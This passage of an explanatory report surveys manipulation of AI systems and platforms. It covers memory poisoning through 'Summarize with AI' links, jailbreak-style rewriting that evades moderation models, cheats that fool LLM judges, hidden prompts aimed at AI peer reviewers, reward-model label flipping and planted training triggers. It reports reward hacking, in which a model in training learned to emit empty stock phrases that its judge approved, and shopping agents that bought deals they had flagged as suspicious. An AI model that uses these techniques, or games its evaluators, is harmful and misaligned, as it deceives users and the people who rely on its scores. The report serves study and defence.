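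Much of the gap between 33% and 5% may come from how the questions were worded. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and as someone trying to spread it would. Two-thirds of its questions therefore invited a false answer. The two teams also used different claims and chatbots, so the lower figure does not show that the higher one was wrong.

Neither test separates the effects of training from those of web search. A chatbot that links to a recent article has probably found it by searching, as in Germain's hot dog example. To show that the network had influenced training, researchers would need to turn off web search and find a model repeating claims that appeared almost nowhere else. The data-void explanation fits the published evidence better, but some of the network's millions of articles may still have influenced a model. The explanation is also compatible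 with deliberate manipulation, because people can fill a data void on purpose. An assistant that finds their articles will spread the claim whatever its model learned in training.

### Planting notes in an assistant's memory

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant and asks it to summarise the page. Microsoft found companies using these buttons to plant notes in the assistant's memory, which it calls "AI recommendation poisoning". It works like this:

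1. The company puts a link behind the button. The link leads to the assistant's website, and its address contains a request that the company has written in advance.
2. The visitor clicks, and the assistant opens with that request already in the box where the visitor would normally type.
3. The request asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
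4. If the attack works, the assistant saves this as a note, alongside genuine ones such as the visitor's dislike of hard-shell luggage.
5. Weeks later, the visitor asks for a recommendation, and the model treats the note as the visitor's own preference.

The assistant has difficulty recognising this attack because the request looks as though the visitor wrote it, whereas an instruction hidden in a web page arrives as part of the page. Visitors could read the full address before clicking, but few do.

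Over 60 days of reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic, Microsoft found more than 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and law. All 31 were real businesses, including a security company. Some only asked the assistant to remember them as a source, while the most aggressive tried to save whole paragraphs of advertising in its memory. Companies need no special skill to use the buttons, because free tools generate them.

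These figures count attempts and do not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many recommendations changed as a result. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The true number of companies could be much higher, because a review of email traffic would miss buttons that appear only on websites.

Microsoft makes the Copilot assistant and sells security software, including a product that can search for these links, so it has an interest in publicising the threat and in appearing to have dealt with it. It says that Copilot filters known attacks, separates users' instructions from outside content and lets people view and delete what it remembers. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. It gives no success rates for Copilot or any rival.

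### Fake companies, risky shops and false bargains

Three commercial tests in the autumn of 2026 examined whether AI assistants recommend companies, shops and products that a careful person would avoid.

Fractl, a marketing agency, placed an invented company alongside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94–100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). Two recommended it less often or added caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model tested, consistently left it out and explained that it could not verify the company. Fractl sells digital PR, so it benefits if clients think online coverage determines what AI recommends.

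Most of these models did not exclude a company for lacking independent evidence. Because the test used a frozen context, it does not show how hard it would be to get a fake company into real search results.

Podqi, which sells brand protection, and Gauge, an AI search analytics firm, asked the live versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five kinds of shopping question about 151 brands. A risky website appeared in 9% of the 6,795 answers. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Infobae reports that Podqi's customers include Madhappy, one of the brands in the test.

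Of the 718 risky sites, 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were dead, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). A dead site cannot cheat anyone today, although a fraudster could later buy its address. The assistant also did not recommend every risky site it listed. In 57% of the answers with a risky site, or about 5% of all answers, it presented the site as a place to shop. It warned about the site in 9% of the answers with a risky site and listed it without comment in the rest.

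ChatGPT also warned users in 24% of the answers in which it showed a risky site, compared with 2% for Perplexity, according to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*. Podqi chose the brands in advance, including streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, and used different AI models to classify the sites in its two rounds of testing. The percentages may therefore not apply to ordinary shopping.

Google said it was pleased that Gemini had done best, and added that it shows links so people can check. OpenAI said it was still improving its safeguards. Perplexity called itself consistently the most accurate AI in research tests, but did not explain why it had described the wrong site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy. Infobae reports that a separate test of more than 72,000 questions about British shops also found Perplexity the weakest of the three, with faulty addresses in 10% of cases,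 compared with 5% for Gemini and 4% for ChatGPT.

In the third test, *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did Christmas shopping in invented online stores. In 3,240 of the trials, the options included an implausible bargain, such as a $6 candle with a perfect rating from 39,000 reviews beside similar candles for $24–40. The models chose the bargain 1,202 times. Slobodan Manic publishes No Hacks and writes a column for a search-marketing magazine, so a striking result is useful publicity for him.

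The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026) that AI agents bought fake discounts in 37% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 never did so in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, did so in 60% of its attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 16%. Models bought the fake discount in 19% of trials when the shopper stated no preference, 40% when asked for the best product and 53% when asked for the best value. They chose it 65% of the time when it was listed first, compared with 34% in other positions.

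In 137 of the 315 trials where a model wrote that the offer looked suspicious, it bought the product anyway. No model asked the shopper to check the price. No money changed hands, and Manic used the models directly, not through the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps, which may perform extra checks. The test is therefore better evidence of differences between models than of how often real shoppers lose money.

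### Manipulation or plain error

An assistant can recommend a fake shop even if nobody has tried to manipulate it. When Podqi's researchers asked whether a brand had regional sites, 16% of answers included risky sites, compared with 6% when they simply asked where to buy. Risky sites also appeared for about 40 brands that have no regional shops. A brand rarely publishes a page saying that it has no shop in a country, so a fake shop with the country's name in its address may be the best match a search can find.

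The fraudster behind that shop is trying to deceive shoppers, but may never have thought about AI. After Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer, stopped trading independently, copies of its website appeared among ChatGPT's sources. Android Authority's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products* reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver suspected deliberate "AI poisoning", but whoever made the copies could equally have been targeting people using ordinary search engines. According to Infobae, OpenAI said it had removed the sites from its search index.

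A surprising recommendation does not prove that somebody interfered. For Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, a tester gave three Claude models the same 20 real products and the same short request in each of six searches. The three models did not all agree in any search. For coffee beans, two of them favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 chose a medium roast in 48 of 50 runs. If a roaster sells well through one assistant and badly through another, the models may simply have different preferences.

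The Fudan team could trace its effects because it had planted unique details and checked beforehand that they were absent. Investigators of real campaigns seldom have that advantage, since the answer links to a page but doesn't show who paid for the page. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that suddenly change subject, near-identical posts on several sites and new pages that AI services cite unusually quickly. An honest product launch can produce some of the same signs, so proving manipulation usually takes outside evidence, such as a payment record.

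## Moderation models: letting content through and silencing it

People can manipulate moderation to get prohibited content through, as a gambling promoter might, or to remove content that breaks no rules, as a government might to silence its critics. The first is easier to measure, because researchers can submit disguised posts to a moderation model and count how many pass. To measure the second, they would need to know which removals false reports or votes had caused, and usually only the platform has that information.

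### Rewriting a post until it passes

Small edits have fooled moderation models for years. In February 2017, Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective, a tool that scores how toxic a comment is. That same month, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) showed that slightly altering the insulting words in nine sample comments from the tool's website lowered their toxicity scores from 79–91% to 2–20%, though people could still read the insults easily. The tool also gave high scores to comments that weren't insulting. Adding "not" to reverse the meaning of the insults only lowered the scores to 65–84%.

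Nine hand-picked comments can't show how often such edits worked, but *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found shortcomings after Google had updated the model. By then, researchers were using Perspective as the standard measure of toxicity, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

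Many platforms now use language models, which are better at working out what a disguised post means. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba tested how well these models moderate when an opponent keeps trying to evade them. The researchers collected 5,002 posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The posts contained pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, or advertising meant to draw customers off the platform.

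The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar meanings and disguises, and attacked each group as a whole:

1. A language model rewrites every post in the group using one shared strategy.
2. The moderation model under test decides whether to block each rewrite and gives its reasons.
3. The attacking model compares each rewrite with the original and scores how recognisable the harmful meaning still is.
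4. It then studies the failures and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if the group's average result improves.

This continues for 12 rounds. A rewrite counts as a success only if it gets past the moderator and scores at least 0.5 for keeping the original meaning. Without the meaning threshold, turning a gambling advertisement into a weather report would count as a success.

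The table shows the percentage of posts each of the seven leading models missed before any rewriting, and the attack success rate after 12 rounds.

| Moderation model | Missed before rewriting | Success after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5 | 82.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 86.2 |
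| GLM 5.1 | 43.3 | 88.8 |
| Average | 38.4 | 80.3 |

The attack's average success rate against small open models was 91.2%. Three of these models received extra training on 5,000 posts from a real moderation platform, half of them harmful, but this hardly helped. The success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model and rose slightly for the other two. The training posts were a fixed set, so they may have taught the models to recognise familiar disguises but not the new ones the attacker invented.

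The leading models did best on abusive posts, where the attack succeeded 62.5% of the time, and worst on pornography, where it succeeded 91.7% of the time.

### Can people still understand the rewrites?

A language model scored whether the meaning had survived, so people checked a sample of 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. They agreed with the model on 228 (84%) of the 272 it had scored as still recognisably harmful. They also recognised harmful meaning in 128 of the 166 it had scored as too garbled.

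Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rates are conservative, which is plausible but not certain. If 84% of the counted successes are real, the 80.3% average falls to about 67%. Adding the successes that the model failed to detect would raise it again, to 82% at most, but only if nearly all the other rewrites had also passed moderation. Both figures are far above the 38.4% that the models missed at the start.

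The attack's success also depends on which model the attacker uses for rewriting. With a DeepSeek model, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. With GPT-5.5, it succeeded only 12.3% of the time, mainly because GPT-5.5 usually refused, issued a warning or wrote something harmless.

The researchers chose posts that had already escaped moderation, so 38.4% is not the share of all harmful posts that these models would miss. They used only Chinese text, and the same disguises may not work in other languages. They also included no innocent posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score on this test.

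### False reports

An attacker can try to silence someone by reporting their posts. In December 2021, Meta (2021) announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. They submitted hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints, mainly from real and duplicate accounts, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*. Many also ran fake accounts that posed as their targets so they could report the real accounts as impostors. BusinessWorld reports that earlier that year Facebook had removed E47, a separate Vietnamese group that organised its members to report posts they disliked.

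These cases show that people organise false reporting on a large scale, but not how often it works. The published figures count complaints, not wrongful removals. Meta's *Security* page says the company has taken down more than 200 hostile networks since 2017, but that total combines mass reporting with covert influence operations and espionage.

One person interviewed for *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of why people report posts, said that friends and colleagues had their accounts suspended after hateful users reported them for spam or other invented offences. The interviewee could not see how the platform had reached its decision.

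Most reports may still be honest. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that the number of reports each Yahoo Answers user made was closely related to the number the site's inspectors upheld, even though the site did not penalise false reports. But a site-wide pattern can hide a campaign against one person. For example, 1,000 false complaints about a single activist would make up only 0.1% of a million reports.

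### Corrupted training labels

A moderation model learns from examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. Anyone who can change enough of those labels can change what the model blocks, without altering the posts it later screens. Suppose a forum trains its model on user reports, and the training data includes 100 comments that mention a trade union, five of them labelled abusive. If the union's opponents post 200 harmless comments about it and report them all as abusive, the share labelled abusive rises from 5% to 68% (205 of 300). The model may then learn to treat any mention of the union as a sign of abuse.

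Something similar happened to Perspective by accident. Most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, and people had mostly labelled them correctly. But the model learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity, so it gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that contained them, according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020). This shows that a skewed set of examples can lead a model to silence particular groups.

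There is less evidence of attackers deliberately corrupting moderation models through their training data. Hosseini and colleagues noticed that Perspective's website invited visitors to correct its scores, and warned that attackers could use these corrections to teach the model that certain insults were harmless. They did not test the idea or establish whether the model learned directly from the corrections. In the experiment mentioned earlier, changing 1% of the training examples planted trigger phrases in a model. This shows that poisoning can work, but the experiment made the model produce harmful text and did not test moderation.

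Platforms can also skew their own training data when they use language models to label it. Kath and colleagues describe research in which some models labelled too few posts as abusive, while models with more safety training labelled too many. A classifier trained on either set of labels could copy the error.

### How Community Notes measures agreement

Community Notes, X's crowd-written fact checks, can also be manipulated in both directions: a group can try to hide a sound note or promote a bad one. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's software then estimates each rating with this formula:

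predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general mean, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is apart from its viewpoint. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The software works out all these values only from the ratings, with no information about anyone's politics. In practice, raters with a negative *f*ᵤ tend to be on the left and those with a positive *f*ᵤ on the right.

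The basic rule is that X shows a note if *i*ₙ is above 0.40 and its viewpoint value is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose two notes each get eight "helpful" and two "not helpful" ratings. The general mean is 0.17, every rater has average generosity (*i*ᵤ = 0), and each rater's viewpoint is either −0.5 (left) or 0.5 (right).

Eight left-wing raters find the first note helpful and two right-wing raters do not. The values that fit these ratings are *i*ₙ = 0.33 and *f*ₙ = −1:

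left-wing raters: 0.17 + 0 + 0.33 + (−0.5 × −1) = 1

right-wing raters: 0.17 + 0 + 0.33 + (0.5 × −1) = 0

Four of the five raters on each side find the second note helpful. Viewpoint makes no difference to these ratings, so *f*ₙ = 0 and *i*ₙ = 0.63, and the predicted rating is 0.80 for everyone. X shows the second note and hides the first, even though 80% of raters found each one helpful. Another 50 left-wing supporters would not help the first note, because the formula would count their support as an effect of their viewpoint.

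The example leaves out a penalty that pulls the values towards zero, which lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. X therefore rejects or delays many notes. By January 2025, 7.9% of notes had the status X requires to show them, and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings or agreement.

### Coordinated raters

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when some raters deliberately vote down good notes. Nobody knows real raters' motives, so the researchers ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. They knew how helpful each simulated note was meant to be, so they could count the good notes the system failed to show.

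In one test, the dishonest raters voted down only good notes that leaned a particular way. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they suppressed every good note in the targeted group and left the others almost unaffected. The share of targeted notes that appeared fell from around 20% to 1%. In other tests, where the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, dishonest raters could suppress 90% of the good notes they targeted when they made up between 5% and 19% of all raters, depending on the conditions.

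X's code includes a filter that ignores raters unless at least two-thirds of their ratings match the final decisions. It caught many dishonest raters when there were few of them. In a test where dishonest raters voted down good notes of every kind, the filter failed once they reached about 12% of all raters, because they had changed the final decisions to match their ratings.

About 1.15 million people had rated notes by June 2025, so even 5% would be about 58,000 people. The simulation spread the dishonest raters across all the notes, but a real group could concentrate on a few and might need far fewer people. The system also withheld 30–40% of good notes in the simulation when every rater was honest and unpolarised, so a missing note does not prove sabotage. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a false claim about vote counts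 that got no visible note, although professional fact-checkers had debunked it.

Journalists have documented two attempts to manipulate the live Community Notes system. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts by Conservative politicians and related accounts. An unusually high share of these notes disappeared after X had shown them. The five accounts' arguments were sometimes correct, and it is not known who ran the accounts.

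CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) found that two Telegram channels had asked followers more than 20 times to vote down notes on the channels' own X posts. One had over 160,000 subscribers. After it asked them to vote down a note about Jacqueline Kennedy, the note lost its "helpful" status within about a day.

Neither case proves that the campaign removed the notes, because notes can also lose their status through ordinary ratings, especially on divisive subjects. X did not respond to either outlet's request for comment.

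### X's response

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply from X, since four of its seven authors work on Community Notes. The paper describes its study as complementing the simulation by Truong and colleagues, and does not dispute the simulation's results.

Selvam and colleagues examined the opposite problem, in which a group gets X to show a poor note. The group's accounts first build up rating histories that make them look politically diverse, and then all support the same note. The researchers tested this on a copy of real ratings, not the live service. Among notes with below-median scores, up to 10.7% would have needed fewer than ten extra ratings to pass the threshold. None of the lowest-scoring notes could pass with so few. The researchers estimate that ten accounts would cost about $30 for a month, mostly for the phone plans needed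 to verify them.

These figures cover only the basic formula. X also looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. After this research, X added a check that scores notes using only ratings from volunteers it asked to rate them. If this score differs too much from the note's overall score, X does not show the note. If X asked a random 1% of volunteers to rate each note, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts.

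This new check can block a note that a group has pushed up but, as Selvam and colleagues describe it, does not restore one that a group has voted down. The search for accounts that rate alike could help against both kinds of manipulation, because X can discard those accounts' ratings. The study gives no figures for how often any of these safeguards catches a real campaign.

### Notes written by AI

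Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write Community Notes, which volunteers then rate. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement so that people would still decide which notes appear. A year later, X was showing 86% more notes a day, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Miller, Baxter and their colleagues all work on Community Notes, and comparing two dates can't rule out other causes of the increase.

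In June 2026, one AI writer built by the Community Notes team wrote 52% of the notes that X showed. Among posts with visible notes, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people. AI therefore adds fact checks where people have not written any, but X now depends on one system for many of its notes.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, provide more independent evidence. They ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones, using 108,169 ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and right-leaning raters only about 0.01 higher. X still showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones, partly because the AI notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings. The ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, not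 whether it was true.

AI writers produce more notes, but volunteers still decide which ones are shown, so coordinated voting remains a risk. AI writers may also create a new risk. To save volunteers' time, the Community Notes team's AI writer deletes its own notes if early ratings suggest that they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Its deletion model takes the raters' viewpoints into account, but a few hostile raters could perhaps still get a sound note withdrawn.

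### Defences and their limits

A platform can find its moderation model's weaknesses before attackers do by testing it against an opponent that adapts, as EvoHarmBench does. The leading models missed 80% of the harmful material in that test, whereas a fixed set of posts would have put the figure at 38%. The platform also needs to test the model on innocent posts, or it may reduce the misses by making the model block too much.

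Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users whose posts repeatedly fail moderation. This should slow down an attacker who needs feedback, but the limit would have to be strict, because in EvoHarmBench success rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off. An attacker can also spread the attempts over several accounts, or practise on another model. When Jian and colleagues tested rewrites developed against one leading model on another, 49–55% still succeeded without further changes.

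Human reviewers can catch many of the posts that models miss, because a disguised advertisement only works if people can understand it. When people checked 438 rewrites that had passed moderation, they recognised harmful meaning in 81%. But platforms receive too many posts for people to read them all, and reviewers do not always agree about subtle abuse. Kath and colleagues describe using language models to summarise long threads for reviewers and draft explanations of their decisions. This saves time, but a reviewer who reads only the summary can miss abuse that the model failed to detect.

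Appeals help people whose posts a platform has wrongly removed, and a clear explanation of the removal makes it easier for them to object. But appeals take time, and an activist whose account is restored a week after a protest will have been unable to post during it. They also do nothing about harmful posts that got through, because the people who posted them have no reason to appeal.

Platforms can also give more weight to people whose past reports were accurate. Miller and colleagues report that X already scores people who request Community Notes by how their earlier requests turned out, and uses these scores to help choose which posts AI writers see. X also bases each AI writer's daily limit on its record. A writer with a success rate of 10%, after subtracting notes that raters rejected, may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

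The same idea could weaken false reporting. Suppose reviewers have upheld 2% of one group's past reports and 90% of another's. If each report counts in proportion to its author's record, 500 reports from the first group carry about as much weight as 11 from the second. New accounts would have to start with little weight, as they do under the influence limiter for recommenders, or an attacker could open more of them. The record should also come from reviewers who check the posts, not from agreement with other users. Otherwise a large enough group can make its own reports look accurate, as the dishonest raters did in the simulation of Community Notes.

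## AI judges and reward models that choose between answers

Language models also judge the work of other language models, and anyone who can sway the judge can influence which answer is chosen. A chatbot may write several drafts of a reply and send the user only the one that a judge scores highest. On many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, a judge ranks chatbots by comparing their answers. Some reviewers of research papers ask a chatbot to assess the manuscript. Developers also use judges and reward models to train chatbots. The judge or reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely.

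When an AI judge's verdicts are used to train a chatbot, a mistake the judge makes repeatedly can change how the chatbot answers everyone. A wrong verdict on a single draft reply or manuscript affects only that reply or paper.

### A constant answer that beat real ones

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "model" that gave the same reply to every question. One of their targets was AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, a GPT-4 model compares the entrant's answer with a reference model's and picks the better, so a reply that ignores the instruction should never win.

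Replies that were the same for every question and contained claims of accuracy and completeness won less than 1% of the time. The researchers then wrote a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's form, so that the real comparison seemed to end and a fake one, between two empty answers, seemed to begin. This reply exploited GPT-4's tendency to choose the first of two equal answers.

The researchers added a string of tokens to the reply, changed the string at random, and kept the changes that made GPT-4 more likely to pick the reply. They tuned the string on other, public instructions, so the attack did not depend on seeing the test questions.

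| Benchmark | Constant reply, written by hand | After random search | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval adjusts for length because judges tend to favour long answers. The cheat was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate above the unadjusted 76.9%.

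The handwritten reply won less than 3% of the time with two Llama-3 models as judges, perhaps because they were worse at following instructions. After the researchers refined it with random search, it won about 95% of the time with both. Rewording the judge's form and keeping the original secret did not help much, since a reply tuned only on reworded forms still won 92.1% of the time on the original. A filter for unpredictable text also missed the handwritten reply.

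Anyone who read the answers would notice this cheat immediately, so the people running a benchmark can catch it by reading a sample. But the researchers also attached their text to genuine answers from GPT-3.5, and the win rate of those answers with the Llama judges rose above 90%. This version is harder to spot because the entrant does answer the questions.

### Approval for a punctuation mark

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a simpler weakness by accident while training a model with reinforcement learning. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, the model's response and the correct answer, and checked whether the response matched the answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only stock phrases for introducing a solution, which the judge kept approving.

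This happened because the training process reinforced whatever the judge approved. Nobody had planned it, so it was not subversion, but an attacker could submit the same empty responses on purpose.

The researchers tested ten of them, including single punctuation marks, a blank space and stock openings in several languages. They used five question sets, three in mathematics and two in general subjects. The table shows how often some of the judges wrongly approved an empty response, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set.

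| Judge | Average wrong approvals (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The newest judges in the test, o1 and Claude 4, did better than most of the others, but neither was reliable. Claude 4 wrongly approved 0.7% of empty responses to one set of general questions, but 28.2% of those to competition mathematics problems. o1 wrongly approved only 0.4% on competition mathematics, but 17.6% on primary-school arithmetic. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to the judges developers use now.

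The researchers made the retrained judge by training Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 ordinary examples of right and wrong responses. They added 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence, all labelled wrong. None of these shortened responses matched the ten test responses, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. It agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did, which suggests that it had not simply become stricter. The added examples covered only empty openings, though, and the researchers leave open whether phrases from the end of a solution could also fool a judge.

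Emoji can also mislead judges. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on these models, describes how emoji inserted into words disrupt the way a judge splits text into tokens, making harmful content harder for it to recognise. Cheerful emoji also push the verdict towards "harmless".

### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before publication. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 of these manuscripts. The hidden instructions are a form of prompt injection, like hidden commands in product listings. Some were simple demands for a positive review, while others gave the AI a detailed framework for its evaluation.

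The paper rejects the excuse that the instructions were a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules, because the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests. A trap would work just as well if it asked for something harmless, such as an unusual word in the review. The paper still allows for different motives, from naively copying the idea to calculated manipulation.

The 18 manuscripts are evidence of attempts, but they do not show that any paper got a better review. There may have been more, because authors can include an instruction while a paper is under review and delete it before publication. The peer-review study *ChatGPT* (2025) did manipulate language models that were reviewing the document, by combining hidden text with cues that the topic had changed and refining the wording over repeated attempts.

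Publishers disagreed about whether reviewers should use AI. Elsevier banned it from peer review, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. A ban protects honest authors only if reviewers obey it. If a reviewer secretly gives the paper to a chatbot, the editor sees a finished review and may not know that the chatbot followed instructions in the manuscript.

### How a few labels become a reward

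An attacker can also corrupt the judge itself, by tampering with the data it learns from. Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons, in which a person or another model has read two answers and marked the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, connects these choices to scores:

P(*a* beats *b*) = σ(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)))

Here *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the rewards of the two answers, and σ converts the gap between them into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. The formula also works in reverse, so that the results of many comparisons give the gap:

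*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ = ln(wins for *a* / wins for *b*)

Suppose a company wants a chatbot to mention its brand. The training data includes 100 comparisons between equally good answers, and in each pair only one answer names the brand. Honest labellers have no reason to prefer either, so their choices split 50–50 and the gap is ln(50/50) = 0.

If the company gets five labels flipped in its favour, the split becomes 55–45 and the gap is 0.20. If it gets 25 flipped, the split becomes 75–25 and the gap is 1.10. The reward model has then learned to treat the brand name as a sign of quality.

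Even the small gap can have a large effect when a chatbot chooses among many drafts. Say that it names the brand in 10% of its drafts, and that the drafts are otherwise equally good. If it writes one draft, the user sees the brand 10% of the time. If it writes 16 and sends the one with the highest reward, the brand appears whenever at least one draft names it:

1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81%

A gap of 0.20 is enough for this because only the order of the scores matters. Real drafts differ in quality, so a clearly better draft without the brand can still win. The larger gap of 1.10 would outweigh more of those differences.

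Training by reward can enlarge the gap as well. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, and β is the strength of that penalty. If training finds the best possible balance, and the answers are again equally good apart from the brand, then:

new odds of naming the brand = old odds × e^(gap/β)

With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which raises the share of answers naming the brand from 10% to 45%. A gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds by about 60,000, so nearly every answer names the brand.

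### Poisoned preferences and planted triggers

*Best-of-Venom* (2024) sets up an attack much like this one. The attacker wants a chatbot to speak well or badly of a target such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell or refugees. A language model takes the better answer from a real comparison and writes a similar one that mentions the target in the desired tone. The attacker then adds comparisons containing these answers to the training data. One of the study's two public datasets has 349,000 training comparisons.

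*RLHFPoison* (2023) flips the labels on existing comparisons instead of adding new ones. It chooses which ones to flip in a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness, and compares this method with flipping 5% of the candidates at random. Flipping labels would suit a dishonest labeller, who can change the verdicts but not the answers, while adding comparisons would suit a company that supplies the data.

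Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers often describe such attacks by percentage, which makes large datasets look safe. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They gave larger models more text and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data.

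Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

The trigger in this experiment only made the models briefly useless. It did not make them promote a product, tell a particular lie or favour one answer over another. The researchers did not test whether the trigger would still work after the later training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

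Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They did not test reward models, but they cite other researchers who planted triggers through preference data.

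In the brand example, by contrast, the share of corrupted labels determines the gap. Flipping five labels gives a gap of 0.20 when there are 100 labels, but only 0.002 when there are 10,000. A rare trigger may work differently because it appears in no clean examples, so nothing in the rest of the data contradicts it.

### Rigging the votes on Chatbot Arena

Human votes can serve the same purpose as an AI judge. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It uses the votes to rank models with the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers advertise high rankings, so they have a reason to cheat.

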